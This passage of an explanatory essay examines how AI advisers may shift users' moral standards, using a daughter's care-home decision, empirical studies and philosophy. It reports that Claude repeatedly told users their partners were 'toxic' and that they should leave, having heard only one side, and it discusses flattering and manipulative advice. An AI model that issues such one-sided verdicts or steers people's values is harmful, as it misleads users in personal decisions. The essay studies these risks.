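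The grade depends mainly on how much judgement the user hands over to the AI, and does not depend on whether the AI's judgement was bad or differed from what the user would have decided alone. Someone who followed Enoch's argument and deferred to a more reliable moral adviser could receive the same grade as someone who deferred to a foolish one. The grading is also approximate. It came within one grade of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a loose test of agreement when there are only four grades.

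In the conversations with higher grades, users nearly always asked for the judgement and rarely objected to it. Most often, they wanted a judgement about someone in their lives. In one group of severe cases, Claude told people over dozens of messages that their partners were "manipulative" or "toxic" and that they should leave, though it had heard only the user's side. Some of these users ended relationships based on what it said.

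Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or coming back to express regret. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They detected no distorted value judgements.

That zero is weak evidence that it never happened, because the method relied on users saying, in the same conversation, that something had gone wrong. Someone who has fully adopted Claude's standard would see nothing to regret, and people who did notice a change might not return to tell the chatbot.

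The team did flag some actual cases of value distortion in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave these a thumbs-up much less often than average, whereas they had rated conversations with only the potential for distortion above average. The researchers identified the actual cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected and don't prove that people can tell when an AI has distorted their values. Cases that users never noticed would be among the conversations they liked.

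In the same sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have handed over more of their judgement, or grown more willing to discuss personal matters. Different people may also have been rating conversations.

### Changed answers and changed standards

The experiments measured people's verdicts on particular cases. A verdict depends on both a person's standard and their beliefs about what will happen, so a changed verdict does not by itself show that the standard changed. The daughter chose the care home whether the adviser had changed her forecast or the weight she gave to different considerations, and a slider would have recorded almost the same movement in both cases.

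The advice in the experiments also contained forecasts. The selfish advice about the laptop included the claim that the uncle would probably understand. A participant who believed this could care about the uncle as much as before and still think it acceptable to sell to someone else. In the experiments on flattery, the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants may have applied their usual standard of fair treatment to a one-sided account of the quarrel.

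A new case could help to separate the two explanations. Say that after the advice the daughter has to help her aunt choose between a care home and staying in her own home. The care home scores 8 for safety and 3 for independence, and the aunt's home scores 5 and 7. If the adviser only changed the daughter's forecast about her father, she still gives safety a weight of 0.5. She then values the care home at 5.5 and her aunt's home at 6.0, and recommends that her aunt stay at home. If her weight has moved to 0.6, the values are 6.0 and 5.8, and she recommends the care home. The test would work only if she got no advice about her aunt, and if what she had heard about her father's falls did not change how likely she thought her aunt was to fall. Neither Landes and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report such a test, and their results do not show whether people's standards changed or, if they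 did, whether the change was for the worse.

The moral experiments also don't show how long the effects last, because participants answered in the same session in which they got the advice. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects may fade fairly quickly, since people seemed to respond to the recommendation and not to the reasons. But they also cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with no significant change in the effect two months later. Participants in that experiment discussed factual claims over several messages, whereas most participants in the moral experiments read a few sentences about a stranger's laptop or car.

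Sharma and colleagues could not follow individual users either, because they analysed each conversation separately. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week might be affected for years even if each conversation's influence faded within days, since the next conversation could renew it. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same people's standards repeatedly, and not only right after they received advice.

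## Telling a better standard from a distorted one

If researchers followed the daughter for a year and found that the weight she gave safety had risen from 0.5 to 0.6, they would know that her standard had changed but not that anything had gone wrong. People's values should sometimes change. A man who found old people tiresome at 20 ought to see them differently by 50, and somebody's advice may be the reason he does.

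Whether a change is a value distortion depends on its cause, and a bad cause can have a good result. A brochure might scare a careless son into giving his father's safety the weight it deserves. His new standard would be better than his old one, but only by luck, and the next brochure could change it again. To assess a changed standard, we have to ask both whether it is better and whether good reasons or relevant experience produced it.

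### Satisfaction with a new standard

In the earlier case, the AI adviser changes only the weight the daughter gives to safety, from 0.5 to 0.6, and she switches her choice from her father's own home to the care home.

| Weight on safety | Own home | Care home | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old) | 6.5 | 6.0 | Loses 0.5 |
| 0.6 (new) | 6.2 | 6.6 | Gains 0.4 |

If she reports that her decision used to score 6.5 and now scores 6.6, the comparison means little because the two scores come from different standards.

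Whatever the numbers were, the switch would be a loss by her old weight and a gain by her new one, unless there was a tie. Before the advice, she chose the best option by her old weight, so no other option can rank higher by that weight. Afterwards, she chose the best option by her new weight, so her old choice cannot rank higher by the new weight. The same is true whenever a new standard changes a decision, whether the new standard came from moral growth or brainwashing.

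With these two options, her reported score could also rise whichever way the adviser pushed her. At a weight of 0.3, her father's own home would score 7.1, and at 0.9 the care home would score 8.4. The best available score is lowest, about 6.3, at the threshold where she is most torn. It rises towards both extremes because each option is good on one criterion and poor on the other, and a one-sided weight makes the poor score count for little. If a developer trained an adviser to raise the scores that users report, the training could favour advice that made their standards more one-sided.

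The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit found a similar problem in decisions such as having a child or emigrating. According to *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017), she thought that such a decision involves two personalities, one before it and one after, each with its own basis for being rational. Any claim about which way to go would arbitrarily favour one of them. If she is right, the daughter has no rational way to choose between her old weight and her new one.

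### Learning to value something new

Callard thinks people can rationally acquire new values, and distinguishes this from two other kinds of change. One is self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve a value they already have. When Callard was a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she decided that a good guest should eat the meat they had cooked and learn to enjoy it. She already cared about being a good guest, so she could see in advance what the change would achieve.

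People who aspire work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp. Callard imagines Bill, who has never liked classical music but takes a class, listens to a piece every night and buys a subscription to the symphony. He does not expect this to help his career or impress anyone. He could say he does it for the value of music, but this would sound hollow because he cannot yet appreciate that value. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that reasons like Bill's cannot be derived from the values a person starts with.

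Circumstances can also change people, as when someone gives up meat because the shops no longer sell it. Callard's criterion for changing oneself is whether the person responds to what they take to be reasons for changing. The daughter cultivates herself if she already values her father's freedom and gives safety more weight because a broken hip would end that freedom. She aspires if she suspects that looking after him could matter to her in a way she doesn't yet understand, and spends her Sundays with him to find out. If 20 conversations that all began with talk of falls have only made her more anxious, she has not changed herself in either way.

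Aspiring people often need mentors. Callard's best teacher used to answer her by saying "Another sentence", and she would find that she had more to say. An AI adviser could help the daughter in this way. Callard contrasts this teaching with treating students as customers, who already know what they want, and with treating them as children, who need someone else to decide for them. A chatbot could easily make either mistake.

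Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements, so the daughter cannot use Callard's account to judge whether her own change is an improvement. A bad argument can also seem to be a reason. Someone joining a cult may study, practise and rely on a mentor just as earnestly as Bill does.

The philosopher L. A. Paul is more doubtful that people can choose such changes rationally. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she distinguishes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise from experiences that also change their core preferences. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent fruit, cannot learn from a description how much they would value the taste. Becoming a parent may also change what a person values.

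A year of caring for her father could change the daughter's values in the same way. If it did, an adviser who correctly forecast that she would be glad she had done it would be describing the satisfaction of someone with different values. Paul suggests that a person might still choose rationally out of a wish to have new preferences. Callard objects that this wish would support having a child and emigrating equally well. For the same reason, it could not help the daughter decide whether to move to 0.6 or 0.4.

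### Sour grapes and step counts

Some changes look like learning to the person who is changing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference: a person stops wanting something because they cannot have it, without noticing that this is the reason. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the person wants the thing again once it becomes available.

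Suppose the adviser tells the daughter that no carers are available near her father's home, and within a week she feels that independence never mattered that much. If a carer then becomes available and she values independence as much as before, she had adapted to her options rather than learned anything about independence. An adviser that wrongly left carers off its list could have the same effect, and she might never find out, because the option would not reappear. Elster does not object to people deliberately accepting what they cannot change.

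In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes people who adopt simplified measures as their values. Value capture happens when a person has rich or still unformed values, their surroundings offer a simpler version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to suit them. Nguyen gives the example of a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. He also cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that after a magazine began ranking American law schools, most applicants seemed to aim for the highest-ranked school they could get into and give less thought to what they wanted from a legal education.

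A person can use a measure without value capture if they stay in charge of it. Someone might count steps for three months, ask whether they feel any healthier and stop if they don't. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before, but the measure defines what counts as meeting them. The daughter might still say she wants her father to be safe and independent, but in practice take "safe" to mean a low score on the adviser's falls index. Her weight would still be 0.5, and a questionnaire about her values would probably miss the change.

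Nguyen thinks people do better with values they have adjusted after living by them. He was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rock faces, and flourished when he aimed for elegant movement instead. Institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so individuals cannot adjust them in this way. For example, a falls index designed to compare thousands of residents does not account for one man's weekly card game.

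A chatbot, unlike a step counter, can adapt its advice to each user, which makes crude value capture less likely. But the chatbot might adapt by guessing what suits the daughter, and she would then miss the experience of finding that out for herself. Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong, since a ready-made value saves effort and can motivate people.

### Would her earlier self endorse the change?

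One way to test the daughter's new weight is to ask whether she would have approved, beforehand, of changing her mind in this way. She might have said, "If I'm overlooking something about his health, I want to know." She probably would not have approved of being worn down by repetition. Asking her earlier self which option is best would be pointless, because her old weight would always lead her to her old choice.

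This test rejects some good changes. Before he began, Bill could not endorse a love of music that he did not understand. Someone brought up to despise their neighbours might once have been horrified at the idea of befriending them.

It also accepts some bad changes. Nguyen points out that many people buy fitness trackers because they want the numbers to motivate them. The couple who missed the opera may have gladly agreed in advance to let step counts motivate them, without expecting to give up so much else.

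### Does her later self endorse it after learning how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman builds a test like this into his account of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, autonomy concerns whether the desires that move people are independent and authentic. Mele (2020) quotes an early version of Christman's test in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Roughly, a person is autonomous about a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their reflection must also be uninhibited and at least minimally rational.

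In Christman's later version, a person does not hold a value autonomously if reflecting on it and its history would alienate them from it. According to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons*, being alienated from something in oneself means feeling constrained by it and firmly wanting to repudiate it. If the daughter would feel that way about 0.6 once she saw how she had come to hold it, she does not hold it autonomously.

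The reviewer objects that this reflection is only hypothetical. That seems too weak a requirement, since the daughter could count as autonomous without ever having reflected. With a chatbot, she can at least reflect in practice, because she can reread the conversation. People can rarely check so precisely how their parents influenced them. But the transcript would not show what the chatbot left out.

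A more serious difficulty, and a familiar one, is that it is circular to judge advice by a standard the advice has shaped. Suppose the adviser encouraged her to think hard about her decision but supplied only examples of falls. The adviser would not have inhibited her reflection, and she might read the whole transcript and approve of it. Nguyen notes that people undergoing value capture can be wholehearted and energetic and feel no inner conflict. An earlier version of his paper tried to explain the harm as a loss of autonomy, but he concluded that the argument failed in light of work on how far autonomous people depend on others.

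People may also reject a good change because of where it came from. If the daughter learned that a care home company supplied the chatbot, she might angrily go back to 0.5, even if the chatbot's point about broken hips was sound and she had checked it.

### Would opposite advice have moved her as far?

Suppose an equally skilled adviser arguing for independence would have moved the daughter from 0.5 to 0.4. Her final weight would then depend on which adviser she happened to consult. If the second adviser would have moved her only to 0.45, she may have been responding partly to the strength of the reasons. She could also hear both advisers. If the second moves her by only 0.05 and the two effects simply add up, she will finish at 0.55, just below the threshold of about 0.56, and her father will stay at home.

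A person can fail this test while learning something each time. The daughter would fail it if a true account of a broken hip shifted her weighting one way and a true account of life in a care home shifted it equally far the other way. If she heard only one of them, her mistake would be stopping before she heard the other.

Passing the test can also be misleading. On the night after she found her father on the floor, fear might make the daughter open to any argument for safety and closed to any argument for independence, regardless of their quality. People may also have more room to shift in one direction, as participants may have had in the experiments by Landes and colleagues. It is also hard to judge whether two pieces of advice are equally skilled, especially if the facts favor one side.

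### Can she give and use the reasons without the adviser?

This test measures the moral understanding that Hills thinks people lack when they defer. The daughter passes if, without consulting the adviser, she can explain why safety deserves more weight and sensibly apply that explanation to her aunt. She fails if she only remembers a number.

But people can explain and apply bad reasons too. The adviser might convince her that old people soon stop minding where they live. She could repeat this to her brother, use it to advise her aunt and answer most objections. Nguyen's account suggests that people whose values have been captured may do especially well on this test, because standardised measures make it easy to justify a decision to others. It is easier to cite his four falls last year than to explain what the card game means to him.

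Conversely, people can fail the test even when they have learned something important. After a year of looking after her father, the daughter might be good at judging when he needs help and when he wants to be left alone, but unable to say how she knows. Someone aspiring to a new value may also still need a mentor, because their grasp of it is weak.

### Combining the four tests

The table applies all four tests to six changes. "Yes" means that the change passes.

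| Change | Good reasons or experience? | Earlier self approves | Later self approves | Opposite advice moves them less | Can use the reasons alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill learns to love music | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sound point persuades the daughter, but its source later angers her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sound point about hips persuades her, and one about care homes would have moved her as far | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
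| A year of caring improves her judgement, but she cannot explain it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The couple willingly let step counts run their holiday | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fear makes her receptive only to arguments for safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the first four changes is a case of learning, yet each fails one test. The couple would fail the third test if an equally vivid device that counted operas would have swayed them as much. Their answers would then match those of the daughter who heard a sound point about hips. The frightened daughter passes every test, because she had always wanted to take safety seriously, still feels afraid when she looks back, and can recite the arguments.

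So no combination of answers proves that a change was learning or distortion, and someone still has to judge whether the reasons are good. The tests are more useful for finding out what to examine next. If opposite advice would have moved the daughter just as far, she has reason to hear the other side. If she cannot explain why she now weighs a consideration differently, she can ask whether some experience lies behind the change or only the adviser's word.

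### Changes that people do not notice

To use any of these tests, the daughter must first suspect that her standard has changed. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI decision support can bias how people form values without their noticing. They begin with evidence that an AI's influence can outlast its use. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI made more errors in line with its bias than people who worked without AI. Those who had used the AI kept making more errors in a second task, after it was gone.

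In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts tended to favour that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with their existing view, compared with 30% when it disagreed. A daughter who already worries about falls might therefore be especially unlikely to notice when an adviser exaggerates the importance of safety.

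Buijsman and colleagues add that people often consult an AI when they are uncertain and curious, which makes them more open to influence. They infer that many small changes could accumulate until a person holds values that conflict with their deepest commitments and that they never had a chance to accept or reject. They think the risk is greatest for people whose values AI systems represent poorly, since ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms. For example, an AI adviser that treats care homes as the normal choice might gradually influence a daughter whose family has always cared for its old people at home.

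The evidence does not show this whole process. Classifying an image is a factual task, an opinion about social media mixes facts and values, and neither experiment followed anyone's values over months. Buijsman and colleagues say they are postulating the long-term effect. If it happens, they expect it to be harder to reverse than a lost skill, which people can sometimes recover by working without the AI. Someone with two conflicting sets of values has to rely on one of them to decide which is really their own.

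### Honest advice in unfamiliar situations

An AI might distort people's values even if it had no bias and sincerely tried to help. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued this in 2018, in two posts that now appear on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, part of a site where researchers discuss how to make AI safe. His argument is roughly this:

1. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they learned from, and some inputs fool them even when nothing looks wrong.
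2. Human value judgements also developed in a limited range of situations, so they probably have similar weaknesses.
3. A helpful AI could take people outside that range by giving them new powers and choices faster than their moral thinking can develop. In looking for what people like most, it could also find options and arguments that appeal to them for bad reasons.
4. So an AI could corrupt people's values while trying to serve them.

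Dai imagines someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally produced creatures that seem to be conscious. Most people have no reliable instinct about whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, or whether saving the creatures first would help if no one ever restarted them.

The argument has less force when the choice is between a care home and a parent's own home, because that kind of decision is familiar. Suppose instead that the adviser offers to phone the daughter's father every hour in a copy of her voice, and the calls make him happier. The argument has more force here, because her sense of what a daughter's phone call is worth developed when only a daughter could make one.

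One reply is that a person's values cannot malfunction, because there is nothing else to measure them against. Dai answers that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood or can defend after long reflection seems to have more authority than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting their brain, and a snap reaction to a bizarre situation may be closer to the cosmic ray case. Someone who thinks only actual preferences count cannot give this answer.

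Other researchers replied that people can notice when a situation is strange and reason about it carefully, rather than depend on snap reactions. They added that human reasoning has worked well in many situations that our ancestors never faced. Dai accepted that instinct and reasoning can check each other. For example, someone whose theory of society requires mass killing may stop because it feels wrong. But both can err in the same direction, and he suggested that Nazism and cults show how far people can lead others astray even without AI.

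Another objection is that if nobody can ever recognise these failures, the problem has no solution, and if people can recognise them, an AI that understands people well could avoid them. The second claim is too optimistic, because an AI might know that a question is risky without knowing how to ask people about it safely, since the way it asks could influence the answer. An AI that avoided every such risk might also be of little use.

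Dai's own proposal was to let an AI's ultimate goals depend on what people would conclude if they could reflect in a safe and familiar setting. A critic objected that people in a sheltered setting might never learn what difficult experiences would teach them. The critic's example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who reportedly considered waterboarding acceptable until he agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. A defender replied that people could choose to have difficult experiences when they were ready.

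Much of the remaining disagreement was about priorities. Some researchers accepted that the problem was real but thought it more urgent to build AI systems that try to do what people want, partly because such systems could later help solve it. That seems reasonable if people's values stay sound in the meantime, but Dai worries that they might not.

He thought deliberate manipulation would be even harder to resist. An AI that tries to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, but an AI that tries to protect them has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. A person could refuse to hear any outside arguments. Someone who is sure that their values need no improvement would lose little by this, but everyone else would miss conversations they might learn from.

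## Ways to keep a person's judgement independent

The daughter can make some judgements without the adviser and use them to check the rest. That way she can hear arguments without letting an adviser reshape her standard. Researchers have hardly tested such methods on questions of value, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of task.

### Writing the standard down first

Before opening the chatbot, the daughter could write down her criteria, weights and limits, and what would make her change them. If she recorded a weight of 0.5 for safety, she can notice when she starts using 0.57. She also can't have copied a judgement she made before seeing the advice, so the adviser's later agreement gives her some evidence for it.

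The second experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett showed that advice can still change a person's answer after they have committed to it. A written standard is therefore mainly useful as a record of where the person started.

The daughter could go further and refuse to change the weight she gives to safety at all. The adviser could not then distort that weight, but she could not learn anything from the adviser about how much safety matters. Suppose she is choosing between the care home and her father's own home, and the adviser argues for raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6. Her choice will be worse by 0.4 if she keeps 0.5 when 0.6 is right, and worse by 0.5 if she adopts 0.6 when 0.5 is right.

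Let *q* be the probability that the change is an improvement. Never changing has an expected loss of 0.4*q*, and always changing has one of 0.5(1 − *q*). She could also change only for reasons that survive a check. If 80% of improvements and 30% of distortions pass the check (both figures are invented), the expected loss is

0.08*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the change is an improvement | Never change | Always change | Change only after a check |
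|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With these figures, checking is best when the chance of improvement is between about 32% and 81%. Keeping the standard fixed is better when she has strong reason to distrust the adviser. The check is useful only if it distinguishes improvements from distortions. If 80% of distortions also passed the check, its expected loss at even odds would be 0.24, worse than never changing the standard. That many could easily pass if the adviser supplied both the argument and the test of it.

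Writing down a standard takes little time, but giving it a numerical weight can make it look more certain than it is. People discover some of their aims only when they see what the options involve, so someone who is unsure how much her father's privacy matters would do better to note that than to invent a weight.

### Asking for the strongest case on each side

The daughter could ask for the best case for the care home and the best case for her father staying in his own home, in separate conversations so that the first answer does not influence the second. This would help if she had heard a lot about broken hips and nothing about an ordinary month in a care home. The evidence for this is indirect. Experiments have shown that one-sided moral advice influences people, but the ones described earlier did not test whether hearing both sides leads to better judgements.

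If the same system writes both cases, it may leave the same things out of each, such as her father's card game. Asking for two cases also limits the choice to two options, so she should ask for the best case for an option that is not on her list.

Giving both sides equal treatment can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. A chatbot could write a moving defence of letting a man with failing eyesight keep driving. His daughter would still have to find out which claims on each side were true, and then weigh them herself.

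### Consulting people and systems whose errors differ

A second opinion adds little if it repeats the errors of the first, as the followers of Goldman's guru repeat his. A nurse, a resident's son and her father's oldest friend know different things and probably have different blind spots, but a second chatbot may have the same blind spots as the first.

People can keep their judgement more independent by forming it before they see an AI's. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks instead of making people correct an AI's work. In the breast cancer trial they describe, the radiologist worked independently of the AI, and this saved effort and made the screening more sensitive. In a study of consultants, problem-solving quality was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when the consultants wrote it themselves. The daughter's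 brother should therefore write down his own weights before she shows him the adviser's.

Consulting more people takes time and means sharing private details. Her brother may have a stake in the answer, for example if the care home's fees would reduce his inheritance. Someone who makes different errors is not necessarily a good judge.

### Judging some cases unaided

None of these methods will help much if the daughter loses the ability to judge what she hears. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of moral skill through disuse "moral deskilling". Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, develop her argument roughly as follows:

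1. People become good at moral judgement by practising it often enough, under the right conditions.
2. An adviser that simply supplies answers gives them fewer occasions to practise.
3. Skills weaken when people stop using them.
4. So people who rely on such an adviser may become worse at moral judgement, even if they continue to act well.

Good advice could hide a decline in a person's moral skill until the adviser was unavailable or made a mistake. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add that getting better at something else would not make up for the loss. They regard moral skill as valuable in itself, whereas map-reading is valuable only because it helps people find their way.

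The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from studies of technical skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experienced doctors who had worked with AI for months then found fewer precancerous growths when they performed colonoscopies without it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and it did not measure moral skill.

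Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI should regularly do some tasks without it, much as pilots and doctors have to keep their skills up to date. They know of no results yet on whether this works for AI. They accept that some losses of skill are harmless, such as the decline in mental arithmetic since people began using calculators. But calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to notice.

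The daughter could decide by herself whether her father can safely spend a weekend alone, and ask the adviser only afterwards. When a mistake would be dangerous, she can form her own view first and take advice before acting, so that her father isn't harmed while she practises. She also needs feedback, such as her father's complaints after the weekend, because repeating a bad judgement may only make it a habit.

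### Prompts that make users assess their own understanding

Another proposal is for the AI system to remind users how much of the thinking they have handed over. Maier and colleagues tested such reminders, which they call metacognitive feedback, in an August 2026 experiment with 704 UK adults. Participants practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group had no AI during practice. The other four had a chatbot that offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only if they explicitly asked.

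Two of these four groups received feedback after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the chatbot, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It did not tell them how much help to request next. The researchers also tested a reward scheme that gave 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if the chatbot supplied an intermediate result, and 1 if it supplied the full answer.

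| Group | Participants | Practice problems on which they requested the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two feedback groups with the two AI groups that got no feedback. Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51). In simple averages, the groups with feedback scored about 66% on the six-question test and those without it about 60%, a difference of about a third of a question.

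The evidence for both effects is fairly weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Both results counted as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test only for effects in the predicted direction (one-sided tests). The researchers found no clear benefit from the reward. They also found no clear harm from AI access alone, perhaps because people had to ask for full answers.

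Feedback seems mainly to have made people less likely to keep requesting full answers once they had started. About 38% of people who got feedback alone requested at least one full answer, almost the same as in the AI-only group. But after requesting one, people without feedback requested another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% of the time for people with feedback.

Maier and colleagues also asked participants to predict their test scores and rate their confidence in each answer. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. So the reminders changed how people used the chatbot but did not measurably improve their ability to judge what they understood. The test came straight after practice, so the experiment does not show whether any skill lasted.

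It also measured skill at fractions, not at setting standards. A similar prompt might remind the daughter that the adviser suggested the weights in her last three decisions, and ask her to explain the latest one without looking back. This could reveal that she was copying, but not that her explanation was good. Such prompts would also slow people down, and a system that chose when to give them could make users doubt some of their views more than others.

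### Three designs for a moral adviser

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, also propose an adviser designed specifically for moral questions, which would apply the user's own moral criteria. Their starting point is that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may put a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. The adviser would gather such facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's values. It could ask questions to learn these values, and experts could add basic limits, such as a rule against recommending theft.

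This design mostly respects people's existing values and helps them apply those values. Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that users would judge the advice by the same criteria they had given the adviser. They answer that surprising advice would make people reconsider. For example, a person who asked for strictly utilitarian advice might be told to give away most of their income, and then decide either to give more or to abandon utilitarianism.

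This works only when a standard leads to advice that surprises the user. When the daughter mistakenly gave safety a weight of 0.8, the strict nursing unit did not surprise her, because it looked like the good answer she expected. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also worry that people would feel their moral work was finished once they had entered their values. The design might also sometimes influence those values, since Giubilini and Savulescu would ideally like it to act as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader".

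Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer Lara and Deckers's design for an AI that questions users as Socrates did. It would ask why they think a reason is their best, what they mean by a word, and whether they have noticed that two of their claims conflict. It would also point out factual errors and signs of bias. If the daughter had to explain what she meant by "independence", she would get practice in weighing and revising her standard. But a person can answer every question consistently and still have a bad standard.

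The third design is more a test for the other two than a separate machine. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish authority machines, which users are meant to obey, from inspiration machines, which prompt users to work things out themselves. Someone can tell a friend that it is raining, or point to the window so the friend sees the rain. Pointing works even if the friend does not trust the person pointing. Similarly, an unreliable adviser could still teach the daughter something, provided she judged its suggestion for herself.

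| Design | What it might do for the daughter | What she would practise | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies her stated values | Find the option that scores highest at her weight | Stating her standard | Serve a mistaken standard efficiently |
| Questions her | Ask why a fall matters more than a lonely winter | Weighing and revising | Challenge only one side |
| Inspires her | Mention the card game and let her decide what it is worth | Noticing what matters | Select what she notices |

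All three are philosophical proposals, supported by argument rather than by trials showing that they improve users' judgement. Success would also mean something different for each. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want an adviser to improve people's moral motives, but the daughter could become more willing to make sacrifices for her father and still misjudge what he needs.

Asking questions can also steer people. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai note that a pointed question can work as an assertion, such as asking a diner "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" Sincere questions also direct attention to some things and away from others. Suppose the adviser challenges all five of the daughter's reasons for independence and none of her reasons for safety. If she has a one-in-five chance of dropping each challenged reason, she will lose one reason for independence on average, even though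 the adviser recommended nothing.

No finite list of questions can avoid this completely. She could reduce it by asking the adviser to challenge both sides equally and by writing some of the questions herself. The inspiration design also depends on how she treats the adviser's suggestions, because she could follow them as obediently as orders. It also requires more effort from people who often turn to an AI to save effort.

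### A procedure for the daughter

The daughter can combine several of these methods in about a week. On the first evening, she asks her father what he wants before she consults the chatbot. He wants to stay at home, keep his dog and go on playing cards. She writes down that safety and independence have equal weight, that the dog must come with him if he moves, and that she would give safety more weight if a fall threatened his independence as well.

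The next day she asks the adviser for options and probabilities but no recommendation, and compares its list with the council's. The limit about the dog rules out the sheltered flat, which leaves his own home slightly ahead of the care home. Because the ranking changes at a weight of about 0.56, she knows she needs to think carefully about the weight she chooses.

She then asks for the strongest case for each option in two new conversations. The argument that a broken hip would end her father's evening walks persuades her that safety may deserve a weight of 0.6, which would favour the care home. She closes the chatbot, writes the reason in her own words and waits a day. Her brother, who has not seen the adviser's answers, independently chooses 0.55.

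Part of the daughter's reason is a factual claim about falls, so she phones a nurse at a falls clinic. The nurse explains that the stairs are the main danger and that the father could sleep downstairs. The daughter raises the safety score for his home from 5 to 6.

| Weight on safety | Own home, sleeping downstairs | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (her first weight) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.55 (her brother's) | 6.9 | 6.3 |
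| 0.6 (after the adviser's argument) | 6.8 | 6.6 |

His own home now ranks first at any weight below 0.625, so she doesn't have to decide whether 0.6 is an improvement. Her father agrees to move his bed. She plans to reread her notes in three months to compare her original standard with what she thinks then and with how he is living. When her aunt needs similar help, she makes up her own mind before asking the adviser.

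If the nurse had had nothing useful to suggest, the daughter would have had to choose between the weights without proof of which was right. She would still have had a clear reason to examine and some independent opinions, and her father's wish to stay would have counted heavily. If a hospital were discharging him the next morning, she would not have a week, but she could still write down her standard before asking for advice and arrange a short stay that he could easily reverse.
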